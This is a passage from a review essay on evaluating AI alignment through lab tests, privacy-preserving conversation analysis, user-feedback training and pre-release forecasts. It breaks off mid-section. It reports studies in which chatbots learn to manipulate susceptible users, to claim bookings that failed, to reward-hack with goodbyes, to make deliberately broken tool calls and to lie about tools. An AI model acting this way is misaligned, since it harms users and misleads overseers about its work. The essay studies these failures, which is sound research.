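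Vishwarupe and colleagues infer that a claim about alignment should name the level of its evidence, whether that is the model, a single response, an interaction or a deployed system. This is sensible advice, but their experiment involved no live users and no deployment. They varied *S* in a laboratory and measured the result, which is good evidence that laboratories can study a large part of interaction before release. They object to testing a model without its surroundings. They describe the experiment as a stress test and propose a study with real participants as the next step.

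*Operational Alignment* proposes a pre-deployment audit that also uses controlled changes. The auditor keeps the facts of a decision the same and changes one realistic condition at a time to find which one makes a model break a rule it should follow. This covers conditions that an auditor can list. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) points out that in-house red teams tend to work from harms that developers have named rather than those that users would name. The auditor's list may therefore be too short.

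### Studying conversations without reading them

A developer with millions of users could add to the list from its records, but people tell chatbots things they would not want its employees to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study conversations while protecting users' privacy. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as its topic, leaving out private details. A program groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio drops groups that come from too few conversations or accounts. Another model then checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information. The analyst sees only the remaining groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

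The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When Anthropic checked Clio on 5,000 real conversations, it found no private information in the final summaries. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from such summaries, which is a reason not to treat Clio's privacy protection as complete.

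Clio is good at revealing how people use a model, which is the *p* part of the misbehaviour formula. It showed that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than those in English to be about elderly care. It also exposed a network of automated spam accounts whose individual conversations looked harmless. Developers in California might have guessed the pattern in elderly care, but they could hardly have found the spam network in a laboratory.

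Clio's privacy rules make it much weaker at finding rare failures. Suppose it drops every group with fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of a million, a pattern that occurs less than once in 20,000 conversations can't form its own group, so the analyst will probably never see it. Tamkin and colleagues present Clio as a complement to testing before release.

### The values a model expresses

Anthropic used the same approach to find out which values Claude expresses in practice. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on facts. They then used a model to identify the values that seemed to guide each of Claude's responses. For instance, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit them, advice to reshape the role suggests that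 Claude values "personal agency", while advice to learn from the job suggests "professional growth".

The list contained 3,307 values. A few appeared in all kinds of conversations, including helpfulness (in 23.4%) and professionalism (in 22.9%). Many others depended on the subject. Claude stressed healthy boundaries in relationship advice, historical accuracy in disputes about the past, and human agency in discussions of technology. Claude usually supported the values that users expressed, but strongly resisted them in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

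This variation supports the argument about interaction, because a questionnaire that asks a model to rank ten values would miss most of it. The researchers also found rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which led them to possible jailbreaks. However, they say their method can't be used on a model before release and doesn't replace testing. Once they have published the pattern, a laboratory can write questions about relationships and check whether the next model still respects boundaries.

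The study is weaker evidence of what people want. More than half of the conversations contained no explicit statement of the user's values. In about a fifth of the supportive exchanges where a user did express a value, Claude expressed the same one, and Huang and colleagues could not say whether this was proper responsiveness or sycophancy. They would need to know whether agreement served the user, which a transcript seldom shows. Claude models also did the classifying, so they may have overcounted helpfulness in another Claude model's responses.

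### Emotional use of ChatGPT, observed and tested

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined observation with an experiment in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection and dependence. They concentrated on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud. They also received 4,076 replies to a user survey and followed about 6,000 of the heaviest voice users over three months.

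Even among these heavy users, most showed almost none of the signs, but a small group showed them regularly, some in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use grew for some people during the three months and declined for others. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or something else in people's lives caused these changes.

The experiment was a 28-day randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, practical topics or no set topic). This made nine groups, each with about 109 people who finished. Participants answered questions about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

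Random assignment helps separate the effect of voice from the preferences of the people who choose it. In an early sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, ChatGPT's own messages showed emotional signs more often in text than in either kind of voice. The most likely explanation is that, in ordinary use, people who already wanted an emotional conversation chose voice. The comparison is imperfect, however, because participants in the voice groups could also type.

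Among participants who used ChatGPT for equal lengths of time, those who used either the neutral or the engaging voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than those who used text. Participants who used the neutral voice for a long time lost the advantage in problematic use and also socialised less. The type of voice may itself affect how long people talk, so these comparisons need care. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the largest group had the engaging voice and no set topic.

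Two of the trial's most quotable results are observational. On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks and also spent less time with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether either change would have happened without it. People who used it longest ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to it more. Also, 61% of the recruits never finished. If those who disliked the experience, or grew uncomfortably attached, were more likely to leave, the results from the remaining 981 could be misleading.

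Observational studies included people at the extreme, whom the trial was probably too small to include. If one person in 10,000 becomes dangerously attached to a chatbot, a trial of 981 people has only a 9% chance of including one. Even if none of the 981 had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% by the rule of three, which would be 1.2 million of the 400 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

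### Conversations that may weaken people's judgement

Anthropic has since looked for a subtler harm, which it calls disempowerment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ask how often a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's deeper values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a government plot against them has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, whether or not the user acts on that belief.

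Researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A weaker model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, moral judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality was the most common, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%). Severe potential to distort moral judgements or actions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability.

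The rates behind these averages vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A company that judged the model by programmers' experience would see almost none of the problem. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion alone each day.

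Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, which is accurate enough to describe common patterns but imprecise for counting rare ones. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion would be false alarms. The first screening also missed about one relevant conversation in ten.

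Some conversations seem to have led to actual harm. Users sent a partner or relative messages they had asked Claude to write, then came back to say that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The researchers found signs of regrettable actions in 0.018% of conversations and signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

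This kind of regret is the best support here for the claim that people discover what they want partly through use. Before sending such a message, the user wanted Claude to write it, and would probably have said so in a survey. Claude would also have passed a laboratory test of how well it wrote the message.

But users are poor judges of this failure while it is happening. In a separate collection of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when people's actions or moral judgements had gone wrong, which they often noticed and regretted. A developer that waited for complaints or trained on the ratings would miss, or even encourage, the distortion that people don't recognise. Anthropic found it by deciding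 what to look for and searching the records.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may instead reflect a preference for deferring to someone else on certain decisions, as many people do with a doctor, without regretting it. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 invented conversations. Selecting the responses it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common, so replacing users' ratings with a laboratory's reward model doesn't remove the problem by itself.

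The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have caused this, but it's also possible that more vulnerable people began giving feedback or that users became more willing to confide. If Anthropic had kept a random share of users on the old model, it could have distinguished the first explanation from the others.

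### From harmed users to a test

Some researchers start with people who have already been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the records of users whose beliefs lost touch with reality during long exchanges with chatbots. One of them died by suicide, and others damaged their careers and relationships. The chatbots encouraged users' grand ideas about themselves and used affectionate language, and the AI was often treated as sentient. Conversations with romantic or friendly themes were extremely long. The study includes only people who were harmed, so it can't show how often such conversations lead to harm, but it describes how the harm develops in far more detail than Clio's summaries can.

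*DelusionEval* (2026) turns real conversations into a laboratory test. The researchers built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 users, gave them to current chatbots, and checked the replies for behaviours associated with delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed these behaviours a year after OpenAI had acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

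This is evidence for both sides. Testers would have struggled to invent 12,591 turns of such conversation, and real people had to live through them first. But continued public use had not led developers to remove the fault, and they can now run the test before every release. Because the test uses a fixed history, it can't show how a user would have answered a more sceptical chatbot.

### What a developer can learn without general release

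Supporters of laboratory testing can point out that the OpenAI and MIT trial didn't depend on ChatGPT being public. The researchers recruited adults, obtained their informed consent, gave them special accounts and paid them $100 for completing the trial. A developer could run the same trial with an unreleased model. Phang and colleagues thought experiments on emotional well-being should require informed consent, which developers don't obtain in an ordinary release.

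Studies with recruited participants have shown things that platform records could not. *Tailored to you* (2026), which follows users of personalised models over time, reports that one group of experiments found sycophantic advice can make people less inclined to act for the good of others. In another study, people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Neither that randomised trial nor a second one, both cited by Sharma and colleagues, found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. A chatbot's records might show that users were pleased and followed its advice, but not whether their well-being improved.

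Trials can also show benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to a purpose-built well-being app became slightly less lonely and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging, compared with students without it. The effects were very small, but the comparison group makes it easier to attribute them to the app than to attribute the changes in the ChatGPT trial to ChatGPT.

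Surveys and public consultation can reveal what people want before they use a product. Huang and colleagues mention earlier projects that trained a model on input from the public and compared people's preferences across countries. These methods are better for learning what general principles people favor, such as how a chatbot should treat a politically divided audience, than for learning about wishes like those of the users who regretted their messages.

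Severe harm is the hardest thing to study with volunteers. An ethics board is very unlikely to approve a trial that exposes isolated people for months to a chatbot that would probably confirm their delusions. Paid participants who talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day are also unlikely to form the attachments that matter most. For these harms, records of existing use are probably irreplaceable.

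Records of real conversations can come from models that are already public, because people's loneliness, illnesses and family quarrels don't change much when a company replaces one model with the next. A company with no users would have to rely on recruited participants and public collections such as WildChat. Tamkin and colleagues found that the mix of tasks in two public collections differed markedly from the mix on Claude, so such collections are only a rough substitute.

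### What conversation records leave out

Even a complete record of a conversation leaves out what happens to the user afterward. Anthropic's study of disempowerment looked at each conversation separately and could not follow one person from week to week. If someone stops seeing friends, loses a job or recovers from depression, most of the evidence is outside the chat logs. Researchers can collect it through interviews and repeated questionnaires, with the person's consent, and can compare users with similar people who use the chatbot less or not at all.

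Outsiders also see only what a company decides to publish. To their credit, Anthropic and OpenAI have published unwelcome findings about their own products, but nobody else can repeat the analysis on the same conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives companies a reason to keep such data private even when publishing it would serve the public.

Conversation records leave out the views of people who never used the model. When Claude distorted a user's picture of reality, it was most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. In some conversations it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, without hearing from the partner. The user may rate this advice highly, and it may be right, but it also affects the partner, who appears in the record only as the user describes him. To learn what such people would accept, a developer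 has to ask them, which it can do without releasing a model.

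## Training experiments: what happens when models learn from their users

A company that keeps records of conversations can also train on them. The records contain users' requests, such as for help with a resignation letter. They also contain ratings, meaning any sign of what a user thought of an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a complaint, or a decision to keep the code the model wrote. The case for training on requests is much stronger than the case for training on ratings, and a developer can use the requests alone.

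To train on requests, the developer removes personal details from the logged requests and uses them for RLHF, with paid raters ranking a model's answers. The reward model gives each answer a score *r* that fits the rankings according to

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))*

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The customer supplies only the question, and somebody else decides what makes a good answer.

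A developer that trains on user ratings labels each answer by whether the user who requested it approved, then trains a reward model to predict approval. Most users see only one answer to each request, so their ratings don't show whether they would have preferred another.

### Requests from OpenAI's customers

The best-known example of training on real requests is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so the team had to begin with requests written by contractors. They then offered an early InstructGPT to customers on a website for trying out models and collected the requests people typed there. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts.

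For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers over the FLAN model's 78% of the time and over the T0 model's 79% of the time. One likely reason is that academic collections favour tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two types made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

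InstructGPT had also gone through RLHF, which the academic models had not. A fairer comparison uses the version of GPT-3 that learned only from the contractors' example answers. Raters still preferred it to the FLAN model about 70% of the time and to the T0 model about 73% of the time. Part of that lead may come from the contractors' writing. The test requests also came from the same website as the training requests, though from different customers, which favored OpenAI's models. And because the comparison was with models trained on academic exercises, it doesn't show that customers' requests are better than those a well-briefed team could invent.

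InstructGPT's raters were not the customers who had made the requests, so they had to guess what each customer meant. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. InstructGPT is therefore evidence for training on the kinds of requests customers make, but it did not test letting customers grade the answers.

Developers have since moved on from this recipe. By 2025 OpenAI was training its models first on ideal answers written by people or by existing models, then with several reward signals, one of which was whether an answer fitted the Model Spec. Coding models now learn mostly in simulated programming environments, which developers make as much like real projects as they can.

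### What an average rating hides

Suppose that people ask a chatbot whether to leave their job and start a business. An agreeable reply pleases 90% of them, irritates 8%, and leads the remaining 2% into losses they can't afford. An honest reply pleases 75% and irritates 25%. If everyone rates the reply, with +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and the people who were harmed give a thumbs-down, the average ratings are

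*agreeable: 0.90 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.80*

*honest: 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50*

Training on these ratings favours the agreeable reply, because a thumbs-down counts the same whether the answer was irritating or ruinous. If a ruinous answer is 100 times as bad as an irritating one, the agreeable reply scores 0.90 − 0.08 − 2.00 = −1.18, far below the honest one. Training would favour the honest reply only if a harmed person's thumbs-down counted more than 16 times as much as anybody else's.

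The example makes ratings look more reliable than they would be, because it assumes that people rate the reply after they have lost the money. Most would rate it during the conversation, when they still liked the advice. Anthropic's users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that seemed to have led them to false beliefs. If the 2% who are harmed also approve, the agreeable reply scores 0.84.

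People tend to prefer agreeable chatbots. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot about 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than the alternatives on five-point scales of respect, satisfaction and trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports that people clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally.

It is less certain that sycophancy in existing models comes from training on human preferences. Researchers often measure sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this measure combines how strongly the user's claim influences the model with how firmly the model held its original answer. Training after pretraining mostly changes how firmly the model holds its answers, so more frequent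 changes of answer don't show that it has learned to please users.

### Manipulation of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a chatbot on user ratings. A language model played the users and supplied the ratings, because repeated deployment to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The chatbot was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

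The conversations covered four subjects: personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. At first, every simulated user could be won over by harmful behaviour. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft when users said they were tempted. In the travel conversations, the booking tool failed but the user couldn't see this, and the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking.

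The researchers then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. The background described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result also held when the background did not describe them as gullible.

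Being rare didn't protect susceptible users, because the chatbot could tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 from the 2% of users who are susceptible and −1 from the rest. A chatbot that encourages everybody averages 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would quickly eliminate the behaviour. But a chatbot that can distinguish the two groups can encourage only the susceptible users, and so earn the reward without the penalty. In a real product, it could get the same information from its memory of earlier conversations.

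The attempted fixes worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, and tried four versions of this filter, one based on a written set of principles. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. When users were booking travel, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

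Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored about the same as before training, presumably because the tests included no such users. The added safety examples improved some scores without removing the behaviour. A model that judged conversations like those used in training recognised open encouragement of drug use or extreme political agreement, but it often missed subtler manipulation. A developer that trains on users' ratings therefore has to audit conversations with the same kinds of users, which outsiders usually can't do.

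Williams, Carroll and colleagues decided what each simulated user would reward, and they admit that their set-up for advice about risky actions was unrealistic. The experiment shows what training may do if a few users reward a chatbot for harming them, but not how many real people would. It also counts in favour of laboratory research, because the paper appeared five months before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, which it had trained partly on users' ratings.

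### Hearts at Meta

The clearest experiment with real users is reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts over other signals partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests.

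They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, based on paid raters' judgements, but the predicted heart had a different weight in each. Meta randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
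|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. For the middle version, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because Meta treated every prompt as independent although many came from the same users.

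People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned the association and began saying goodbye. The version with the greatest weight on hearts sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

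Helpfulness scores fell in both heart-trained versions of the model, and safety scores fell too. These results don't support the claim in Han and colleagues' introduction that the model gained hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. The reward model marked down some proper refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where other studies have found signs of dependence. Meta measured whether users liked the replies but not whether they benefited from them.

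The researchers suggest counting hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness. This is sensible, but the paid raters' standard would then limit what users can teach the model. Hearts would affect only the choice between answers that already meet that standard.

### Ratings from people who can check the work

Programmers can judge an answer better than most users because they can run the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a programming tool company, trains its Composer model on customers' responses to the model's work. Cursor can collect responses, update the model, run its usual tests and release the new version in about five hours.

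In an A/B test, customers kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These figures are weak evidence because Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. They are still more informative than hearts, since code that customers keep is usually useful, though it may contain a security hole that nobody has noticed.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making a broken call when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward both times.

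Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use. In a simulation, they say, a cheating model just gets a higher score, but customers who are trying to finish their work will notice. That is true when the cheating gets in a customer's way, but a traveller who is falsely told that a booking succeeded won't notice before reaching the airport.

### How much users' opinions add

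These experiments change the reward, so they don't show how much of a model's improvement could come from real requests alone. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, come closest to separating the effects of the requests and the reward. They trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. In one method, the model rewrote answers that had disappointed the user, using the user's next message as a guide. In the other, a reward model chose between answers using a summary of the user's earlier conversations. Each method had a control that used real requests but no information about the user's opinions.

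The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones. The last column combines how well an answer suited the user with how well it carried out the request.

| Training | Suited to the user | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's follow-up | 52.5% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites with the user's follow-up | 54.6% | 52.0% |
| Generic reward | 52.7% | 47.9% |
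| Reward based on the user's history | 61.0% | 51.3% |

The controls achieved about 71% and 82% of the overall gains without information about users' opinions. On AlpacaEval, a fixed set of questions, the model scored 20.9% before training, 77.0% after training with the generic reward, and 77.9% with the personal one. Users' opinions mattered most for fitting answers to the individual. No control used invented requests, so the experiment doesn't show how much the real ones contributed.

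Training on users' follow-ups raised the overall score by 23.4 points when a reward model filtered out poor rewrites, but by only 2.5 points without the filter. Raw feedback is unreliable because people sometimes ask for harmful things, contradict themselves or give bad advice.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from follow-up messages without a separate reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method shows the complaint to the model and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its first answer. Words that become less likely receive a penalty of

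*log(probability with the complaint / probability without it)*

and words that become more likely receive a reward. An unrelated follow-up changes the probabilities very little, so the model learns very little from it.

After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback, the open model Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were about half as large, and its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. The improvements were modest, and none of these fixed tests measured manipulation or harm to users. In another experiment, the model adapted quickly to the individual tastes of simulated users. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to teach the model bad behaviour.

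### Written principles in place of ratings

A developer can also write down how the model should behave and have another model judge its answers. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. After the model has been trained on the rewrites, an AI judge compares pairs of its answers by the same principles, and the judge's choices are used to train the reward model. In Anthropic's own tests, raters found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. The Constitutional AI model still learned to be helpful from human comparisons.

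Deliberative alignment, the OpenAI method behind the thirtyfold fall in covert actions, goes further by teaching the model the text of the specification. A judge with access to the specification rewards answers that comply with it.

Neither result compares written principles with the ratings of ordinary users, so they don't show which works better overall. Some weaknesses of user ratings are fairly clear without such a comparison. Users can't mark down covert actions because they don't see them. A judge who isn't the user is also harder to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will grade it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses. It may still exploit mistakes that most raters make, or that an AI judge makes consistently.

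Principles are a poor substitute for learning from users on matters of taste. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 60% wanted expert-level answers while 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. Half wanted full explanations, and 36% wanted short ones. No single rule could satisfy all of these users. A principle could tell the model to adapt to each person, but the model would need information about that person, which the person could sometimes supply if asked.

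A model trained from principles still needs requests to practise on, but they don't have to come from customers. Hired testers and a language model wrote the requests for the part of Constitutional AI that dealt with harm. The InstructGPT comparison suggests that a developer who relies on exercises chosen for convenience will train on the wrong mix of tasks. Real requests can correct the mix, even if people made them to another company's model. WildChat's users were talking to older OpenAI models, yet training on their conversations improved Llama and Qwen.

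Old conversations will be less useful for training agents on new kinds of work. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, who changes the instructions halfway through or rejects a solution that passes every test. They expect future agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result. The agents would then have fewer ratings to learn from, but the ratings would be clearer because users would be judging a finished job.

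## Forecasts made before release and checked against real use

A forecast made before release leaves much less room for hindsight than most of this evidence. When users find a failure, one side says that nobody could have foreseen it and the other says that a good test would have caught it. With a forecast, the developer writes down before release that a new model will, for example, lie about its tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies, then counts those lies once people are using the model. If the figures agree, the developer could have known the rate without releasing the model. Any gap between them shows how much the developer could learn only from use.

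The same grader has to count lies before and after release, because a stricter grader after release would make a perfect forecast look wrong. But if the grader misses half of the lies both times, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast rate. A successful forecast therefore shows that the test conversations resembled real ones by the grader's measure, and somebody still has to check the grader's accuracy separately.

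Williams and colleagues ran this kind of test on deployment simulation, the method in which an unreleased model continues its predecessor's conversations.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
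2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers were not already tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions that a grading model will follow for each kind. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, which the company can consider before it decides on a release.
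5. If the company releases the model, the same graders read a sample of its real replies. The researchers then check whether they had missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the direction they predicted, and how close the forecasts came.

An opening can contain many earlier turns, but the old model wrote the replies in them, and the new model adds only one. Preliminary experiments with longer simulations did not improve the estimates much. Longer simulations may help more with harms that build up during a conversation. If each flattering reply made the next one 10% more likely, flattery would be almost seven times as likely after 20 replies, but a simulation of one reply would show only the first small increase.

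### What the researchers forecast, and when

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned unsafe content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

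The researchers used data only from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their conversations. They left out temporary chats, employees, large business customers, programming in Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The results cover only the remaining ChatGPT conversations, which probably include less office work than ChatGPT use as a whole.

The researchers worked in hindsight for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 was the proper test, because they publicly registered their forecasts and scoring rules in advance. They registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore couldn't have influenced the new forecasts, but OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it decided to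 release the model.

### Predicting whether a failure will become more common

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which failures will increase. OpenAI already had a way to estimate this for unsafe content. It tests new models on Challenging Prompts, which are openings from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and uses the results in system cards and launch decisions.

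In 13 cases, a failure's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and difficult prompts existed for that failure. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the large changes.

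Thirteen is a small number of cases, and extremism accounts for much of the gap. No model failed on the difficult extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change at any of the three releases, and the researchers counted this as three errors. The real rates were also tiny, with GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 corresponding to about four replies in a sample of 200,000. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. If we also include small changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation still looks better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

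There is good reason to expect this advantage. Difficult prompts show how a model handles conversations in which earlier models failed, so a developer can use them to estimate some of the *f* terms in the formula for the misbehaviour rate. A random sample of openings contains each kind of conversation in its usual proportion, so the developer can use it to estimate the *p* terms too.

### Predicting how common it will be

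For most comparisons of rates, the researchers used an error factor:

*error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual) and (actual ÷ forecast)*

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 over all the forecasts. The error is the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1, and a forecast of 5 or 20 has an error of 2 if the actual rate is 10.

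Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are always about a hundred times as common as others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with the rates already measured for GPT-5.2. A developer who assumed that nothing would change would also have had a median error of about 1.5. The table shows how the accuracy of the forecasts varied across six of the failures.

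| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best at predicting how often the model would lie about tools. The rate tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. No one could have predicted the increase from GPT-5.2's record alone. But the simulation did not predict that emotional reliance would more than double, which matters because studies of ChatGPT users had already linked heavy use with dependence.

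### The test that the method did not pass

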